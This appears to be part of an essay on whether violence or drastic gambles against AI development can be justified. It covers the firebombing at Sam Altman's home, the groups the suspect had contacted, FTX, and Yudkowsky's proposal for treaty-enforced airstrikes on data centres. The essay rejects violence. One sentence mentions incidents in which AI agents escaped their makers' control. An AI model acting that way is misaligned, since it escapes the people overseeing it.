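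Another commenter thought the guilt by association was exaggerated. He wrote that violent environmentalists have formed their own factions, and he doubted that they had done mainstream climate campaigning much harm. That may be true, but climate campaigning is much older and larger than AI safety, and most people can name a peaceful environmental group, while far fewer could name an AI safety group. An attack therefore probably does the most damage while a movement is new.

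According to the essay, things can always get worse even when doom already seems very likely, and a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would be a catastrophic loss because it would halve the chance of survival.

How much an attack would reduce the chance of survival depends on how much of that chance relies on governments and companies listening to warnings. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and 0.8 percentage points of that depend on them listening. If an attack makes them a tenth less likely to listen, the chance of survival falls to 0.92%. To make up for this, the attack would need about a 1 in 1,240 chance of preventing extinction by itself. For someone who puts survival at 20%, with 16 percentage points depending on governments and companies listening, the attack would need about a 1 in 50 chance.

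The reputational argument is less persuasive to the deepest pessimists. It convinces them only when combined with the claim that attacks don't stop AI development. If an attack has almost no chance of succeeding, even a small loss of trust makes it a mistake.

### The attack on Altman's home

In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit bottle of fuel at two neighboring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m., he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

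They also found a three-part document that he had apparently written. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning," he claimed that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge other people to kill, he had to lead by example and show that he was "fully sincere." The second part was about "our impending extinction," and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The same day, he emailed a version to people at his former college.

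Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man in connection with an attack on an AI company. He faces one count of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. He is presumed innocent, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California noted in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Courthouse News reported that the government asked the court at his first federal hearing to detain him as a danger to the community and a flight risk. State prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, according to the SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026).

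Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry sentences of 19 years to life. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that his public defender said he was in a mental health crisis, had no desire to harm anyone, and had publicly advocated peaceful ways of dealing with the danger from AI.

In June, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have conspired with the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home. She had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment in place of prosecution. His lawyers said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving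 treatment, but they were not pursuing diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

If the defense is right, the attack is poor evidence of what a high doom estimate leads people to do, because people with psychosis often build their delusions from whatever they have been reading or worrying about. But few people follow a case long enough to learn what a psychiatric report says. Within three days of the attack, Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) had called him an "AI doomer" in its headline.

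### The groups he had contacted

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, runs a public Discord server. Moreno-Gama joined it about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence, though in December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act." He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at AI companies' offices, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped using the forum after someone told him it would.

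PauseAI condemned the attack and said it offered the peaceful path. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz wrote that he thought PauseAI's members sincerely opposed violence, but that presenting the group as the alternative to such attacks risked inflaming matters for little gain. He considered a statement by Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, "quite bad." He also insisted that a group isn't responsible for everyone who has posted on its public forum. Yudkowsky responded with his essay on why only law can prevent extinction.

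The attack most clearly disrupted the work of Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US. She was traveling to Washington at the time for a peaceful demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman that when she landed, reporters were asking her about a man she had no reason to think had much to do with her group. She had to alternate between lobbying and dealing with what she called a smear. Stop AI's members were anxious too, and some worried that people would associate them with the attack.

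Some of the blame came from violence that had nothing to do with fears of extinction. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested two people for negligent discharge. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the incident was unrelated and that nothing suggested the home was the target, but Fortune's first accounts conflated the two events. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that gunmen had attacked the house, though it added that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman. It grouped both events with a shooting in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 times at the home of a city councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers." The LessWrong essay had raised the worry that opponents might stage an attack to discredit the movement, but careless association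 did some of the same damage without anyone planning it.

### A threat from inside Stop AI

About five months before the firebombing, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices to "murder people." He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

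Kirchner and Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids, so they founded Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

Both groups clearly rejected violence, but doing so gave neither much protection. After the April attack, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI pessimists, cited the lockdown as a warning sign that they should have heeded. Expelling someone also ends whatever influence a group had over him. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because it gives people an alternative to violence. She may be right, but a group that keeps potentially violent people involved in order to restrain them takes on more of the blame if it fails.

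### Fraud for a good cause

Reckless acts can damage AI safety without being violent. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of the field's largest funders until the company collapsed in November 2022. Within days, the staff of his grant-making fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had promised. Researchers who had done nothing wrong lost money they were counting on, and others had to decide whether to return money that might have belonged to FTX's customers.

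The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed members of the effective altruism movement that December. About half said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's main organizations, its norms or its leaders, and about three in ten had lost substantial trust in its public figures. Average satisfaction with the community fell only slightly and remained positive. The survey reached only people still engaged enough to answer, so it probably missed some of the most disillusioned. It didn't measure what officials or the public thought of AI safety.

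A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, but people still dispute his motives. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his utilitarian ethics. She also said he would have been happy to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails if heads made the world more than twice as good. The reasoning behind a desperate gamble is similar, although FTX was a bid for money and influence rather than a last attempt to prevent extinction. Bankman-Fried has denied stealing from customers, and he told a reporter after FTX collapsed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

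If Sam Bankman-Fried acted out of ordinary greed, FTX is a weaker example of what happens when people break rules for the greater good. But researchers lost their grants whatever his motive. The case also shows that a gamble can do much more damage than the reputational loss alone, because other people had built their plans on the gambler's promises.

### Looking for the damage

It is harder to say how the attack on Altman's home affected other AI safety work. A Stanford report published three days later found that 64% of Americans were nervous about AI products and services, compared with 52% of people worldwide, but those figures are from 2025 and can't show any effect of the attack. A useful poll would have measured the same people's views of AI safety groups before and after the attack.

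Official statements are also a poor measure of the cost to other AI safety work. The US Attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An FBI official said the bureau would not tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders." Both were talking about violence, and neither announced action against peaceful campaigners.

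Altman didn't respond as the LessWrong essay would predict, either. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, called for good-faith debate, and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally." The response was conciliatory, but he also asked his critics to be quieter by mentioning heated words and firebombs in the same sentence.

Officials have not stopped listening since the attack, and the United States and China began their dialogue on AI about five months after it. Incidents in which AI agents escaped their makers' control gave governments a separate reason to worry, so the attack may have harmed the movement in ways that later events more than offset. The dialogue between governments also doesn't prove that Chinese officials would talk to campaigners. Still, the worst outcomes on the essay's list have not visibly followed from this one attack, which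 injured nobody, though a successful assassination might have had very different effects.

The public reaction also didn't entirely fit the reputational argument. Mowshowitz was most frightened by the comments on an Instagram post, where ordinary people with no evident interest in extinction risk were cheering the attack. It reminded him of the reaction to the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Violence may even make opposition to AI more appealing to that audience. This doesn't help pessimists much, because such approval may encourage the next attacker, and the people cheering a firebombing wouldn't be the ones negotiating a treaty.

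### Do the warnings themselves incite violence?

Some critics blame the cause itself, because people who say everyone is about to die should expect somebody to act on it. Weiss-Blatt said Elmore never advocates violence but raises the stakes, and that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose. Policy writer Shoshana Weissmann said people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and had to stop. According to Mowshowitz, a White House official also tried to equate talk about the logical consequences of superintelligence with incitement.

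Warnings about AI plausibly do sometimes push people toward violence. If a million people hear that they and their children will probably die, a few of them will be unstable. But we can't tell from the Altman case how large the risk is. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knows whether the talk on PauseAI's forum influenced Moreno-Gama or whether he went there because of what he already believed. And if Stop AI's account is accurate, Moreno-Gama asked the group about violence and got a firm no.

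Even if warnings about AI were proven to provoke reckless acts, that wouldn't show that people should withhold them. Mowshowitz noted that Weissmann gave no argument about whether AI could end humanity. If it could, silence would leave eight billion people in danger to avoid provoking a few. Soares objected to the charge's hidden assumption that a large enough danger makes any response reasonable, writing that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

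The same charge could silence nearly anyone who warns of something terrible. Some people who want AI to advance faster call anyone who delays it a murderer, because it could cure diseases. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, said an investor had called for violence against him. Another writer Mowshowitz quotes complained about the phrase "stochastic terrorism," meaning speech that makes an attack by some unknown listener more likely. He wrote that American politicians of both parties have accused each other of it and that nobody can disprove the accusation.

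Silence might not make attacks less likely. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, pointed to the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. He thinks ignoring people's fears of AI can cause resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

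Mowshowitz urged campaigners to stop calling AI developers "evil" or "murderers," even if they believe it, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He considers it fine to say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that is a claim about cause and effect, but he objects to calling everyone who tries to build it a mass murderer, because that assigns moral blame.

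A listener who believes the first statement can easily add the second himself, so this distinction won't stop a determined attacker. It could still matter to someone who is wavering and hears the accusation every day from people he admires. Dropping the insults also doesn't weaken the warning, because insults add no information about whether the machines are dangerous.

### "Have the courage of your convictions"

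Other critics make the opposite complaint, that pessimists who condemn violence can't really believe what they say. After the attack, people on social media called them cowards and told them to act on their convictions or be quiet. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves pessimists no acceptable answer, because critics would want the authorities to stop them if they supported violence and feel free to ignore them if they opposed it.

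Yudkowsky had already answered this argument by comparing AI pessimists to people who feared nuclear war but never attacked a uranium mine. The argument also has a simpler problem, because peaceful behavior is strong evidence of insincerity only if sincere pessimists usually turn violent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 1,000 sincere pessimists would turn violent and no pretender would. Learning that someone is peaceful then lowers the odds that he is sincere by only 0.1%. Most people who believe that abortion kills children have never attacked a clinic, and hardly anyone concludes that they are pretending.

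The taunt also resembles the document police say they found on Moreno-Gama. Its author thought he had to commit a crime to prove he meant what he said. The critics who demand such proof presumably don't want anyone to supply it, but they are encouraging the same inference that pessimists are trying to talk their followers out of.

When pessimists say that violence wouldn't work, critics reply that they would evidently commit it if it did. Mowshowitz calls this standard crazy. He says pessimists dwell on effectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, while its uselessness is less obvious. That is a reasonable defense of their emphasis, but an official deciding whether to trust a group still has good reason to ask what its members would do if they believed an attack would work. Pessimists who argue only that violence is futile leave that question open, and a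 plain moral refusal like Mowshowitz's would answer it.

People can also show that they are serious by making personal sacrifices. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay, one reader called a hunger strike "borderline violent" because a death would put enormous guilt on the people building AI. Someone replied that pessimists already try to make those people feel guilty by accusing them of threatening everyone's life. A hunger strike puts pressure on its targets, but it endangers only the person who chose it, and the company's staff can still go to work.

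## Is a ban on superintelligence enforced by airstrikes a desperate gamble too?

Critics accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency because he tells frightened people that violence can't save them, yet in March 2023 he wrote in TIME that governments should be prepared to bomb data centers.

### What he asked for in TIME

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large AI training run. He wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every chip sold. The rules would also apply to their own militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted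 diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

Some opponents claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to "nuke" data centers. He never wrote that, and he explained on Twitter that the risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose data center the allies had destroyed. He opposed any first use of nuclear weapons.

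Even described accurately, the proposal sounds like a desperate gamble. Yudkowsky called it a horrible last resort and didn't expect governments to adopt it. But failure would usually do much less harm than it would with an unverified superintelligence. If governments refuse to sign a treaty, the world is roughly where it was. War over a data center becomes a danger only if major powers have agreed on a ban and somebody defies it.

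### What the draft treaty would allow

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out what such a ban might involve. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure a training run, and inspectors would monitor any run above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two freely available models from 2025, took four or five times the upper limit each. Signatories would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the price of that much hardware at around $500,000.

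A cluster of 16 such chips would need about two years at full speed to reach the upper limit. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three more years at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips.

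An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. If it ordered an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Signatories would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The enforcement article covers anyone credibly suspected of trying to build a superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Outside emergencies, signatories would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, any one of them could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the attack afterward. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give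 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters. The others could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

MIRI offers all this as a starting point. Its staff write in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt such a treaty.

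### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a treaty rests on force, and he thinks writers should say so because euphemisms hide the harm a policy can do. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes force that people can foresee and avoid from force that they can't. A taxpayer knows that he won't be shot if he pays his taxes. The tax may be unjust, but it comes from one of a few governments whose rules he can learn, whereas nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might throw a firebomb. Yudkowsky wants Altman to fear force only from his country, state, county and city, and to be able to avoid it by not building a superintelligence.

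His other argument is that rivals would replace whatever a private attacker destroyed, but a ban that the great powers enforced everywhere would leave those rivals nowhere to work. So he can consistently reject sabotage as useless and support a treaty. This answers the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't show that the treaty is a good policy.

His hardest example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats explain that this terrified the United States and China, which would destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that the country would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, but he would accept the risk.

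Yudkowsky thinks plain threats prevent wars. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's politely worded warnings himself and found them conciliatory. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that some country defies a vague threat and a 2% chance that it defies a plain one, and that each airstrike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the allies would strike in either case, the plain threat lowers the chance of war from 0.5% to 0.1%. But if they would not have carried out the vague threat, only the plain threat creates a risk of war, and its advocates have to show that the ban is worth that risk.

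Days after the attack on Altman's home, the podcast host Shapira debated this wording in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* with John Alioto, an AI engineer. Alioto thought that talk of airstrikes was violent rhetoric that people could misread, though he didn't blame Yudkowsky for anyone's crimes. He thought Yudkowsky should have asked for "sufficient enforcement" instead, which he would have agreed with, understanding that it might include military action. Shapira answered that vague wording invites a weak treaty, perhaps with a fine of a billion dollars a year that someone racing to build a superintelligence would happily pay. Alioto agreed that such a penalty would fail.

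By then they were mostly arguing about words, and Yudkowsky has the stronger case. A policy that includes airstrikes is no gentler if its supporters don't mention them, and countries can't avoid a penalty that nobody has told them about.

### Countries that never agreed

Alioto's stronger objection was about who would get bombed, since the TIME passage makes no exception for allies, civilians or countries that refuse to sign. He imagined France staying out of the treaty and losing a data center in Paris that was only streaming video games. Shapira had been picturing a ban that nearly every country had voted for. He conceded that if only the United States and China signed, and then bombed France or Russia, that could fairly be called lawless.

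The MIRI draft could end up close to the case that troubled Shapira, because the council might never have any members besides the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to join because of the two powers' influence, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions. But they estimate that without worldwide enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. The power to attack countries that haven't signed therefore makes the ban more effective but less legitimate.

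One reader of the TIME article knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a country that hasn't joined it and hasn't attacked anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that his proposal was extraordinary, but pointed to Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The reader thought Israel had been right to strike, but replied that the strike had broken international law and that no treaty had authorized it. Scher and colleagues cite more recent cases, including the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025, which show that states take such actions but not that the law permits them.

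The draft appeals to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article concerns armed attacks, and training an AI model isn't one in any ordinary sense. Abecassis, a co-author, has also described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, though the coalition could strike first. The UN Security Council could lawfully authorize force against a country that hadn't signed, which would meet much of the objection. But any of its five permanent members, including Russia and France, could veto this, and the draft would let a signatory strike without the Council's approval.

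States can also be as lawless as individuals, making exceptions for themselves and using violence capriciously. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that it has to come from a state. He argued that in the English Civil War, Parliament was defending established rules that the king was breaking. Governments can also be badly wrong about the evidence, as the United States and Britain were when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that no longer existed.

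The draft offers little protection against its two most powerful members. Because the council acts by consensus, either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that its own airstrike was unjustified, though each would still use its intelligence services to watch the other. The authors also mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, which would enforce the ban without bombs, but the draft's terms don't include them. The draft does far more to make force predictable and avoidable for a small country than to make it uniform, and Yudkowsky says it has to be all three.

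### Could a ban hold?

Yudkowsky uses the history of nuclear weapons to answer people who say that a ban on superintelligence would require tyranny, a suspicion he himself raised in 2022 about Critch's network of pulse devices. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons and eventually using them. Yudkowsky points out that they were wrong. For decades the weapons spread much more slowly than pessimists had forecast, and ordinary people didn't have to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this although they hated each other.

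The nuclear precedent is good evidence that hostile powers can cooperate when both are afraid, but weaker evidence that a ban could be complete. As Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining the nonproliferation treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those four failures, but if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, it would not survive a single failure of a ban.

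A ban with gaps might also restrain only the most careful developers. One LessWrong commenter refused to sign open letters calling for a halt because, without enforcement, the most ethical developers would stop and the others would continue. Inspections and the threat of force would solve much of that problem, since large data centers need specialized chips that come from very few factories. A secret government project would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who feared one might have to choose between trusting the ban and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves.

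The treaty is still more likely to work than any private attack, because a government can inspect factories and negotiate with its rivals. Even an imperfect ban might give alignment researchers years of extra time.

### The people in the building

Alioto reminded Shapira several times that data centers have staff. Nozick's rule would forbid killing a night guard to stop his employer, unless human extinction is one of the catastrophes for which Nozick left the question open. Yudkowsky's ethical rules are easier to satisfy, because a treaty would require many people to examine the evidence and argue about it first. An ultimatum would also give the staff time to leave.

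The draft is looser than that. It requires signatories to limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," and it lets them skip the milder measures in an emergency. A signatory that thinks a rival is weeks away from superintelligence will see that as an emergency and could skip them.

### The war it might start

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his own policy would cause a nuclear war. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* thought that nearly everyone would agree the proposals were deranged if the risk from AI was about 1%, but that everyone would want to fight the machines if it was 50% or more.

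Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills two billion people, which is 100 million deaths on average. Suppose also that the data center has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence if the allies leave it alone. Someone who is 99% sure that a superintelligence would kill all eight billion people expects about 790 million deaths from leaving the data center alone, so he should favor the airstrike. Someone who puts that probability at 10% expects 80 million and should oppose the airstrike.

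At a 1% chance of war, both should favor the airstrike. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent strengthens the case for it. But Yudkowsky argued that countries convinced of the danger would have reason to destroy a Russian cluster even if Russia were certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. On the same figures, the attack would then be justified only if the cluster had more than a 25% chance of killing everyone.

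If the doom estimate is wrong, the airstrike is the worst part of the proposal because it could start a nuclear war, which governments couldn't undo. The ban itself would also do serious harm in that case, including delaying medical advances and creating surveillance powers that a government could abuse, but governments could lift it when they learned more.

However, governments would bomb a data center under this treaty only if they had become frightened enough to sign it. By then they would have their own experts and intelligence, so they would not be relying on Yudkowsky's estimate. That is a better safeguard than a lone attacker has, but it would be weaker if the countries at risk of retaliation had no part in the decision.
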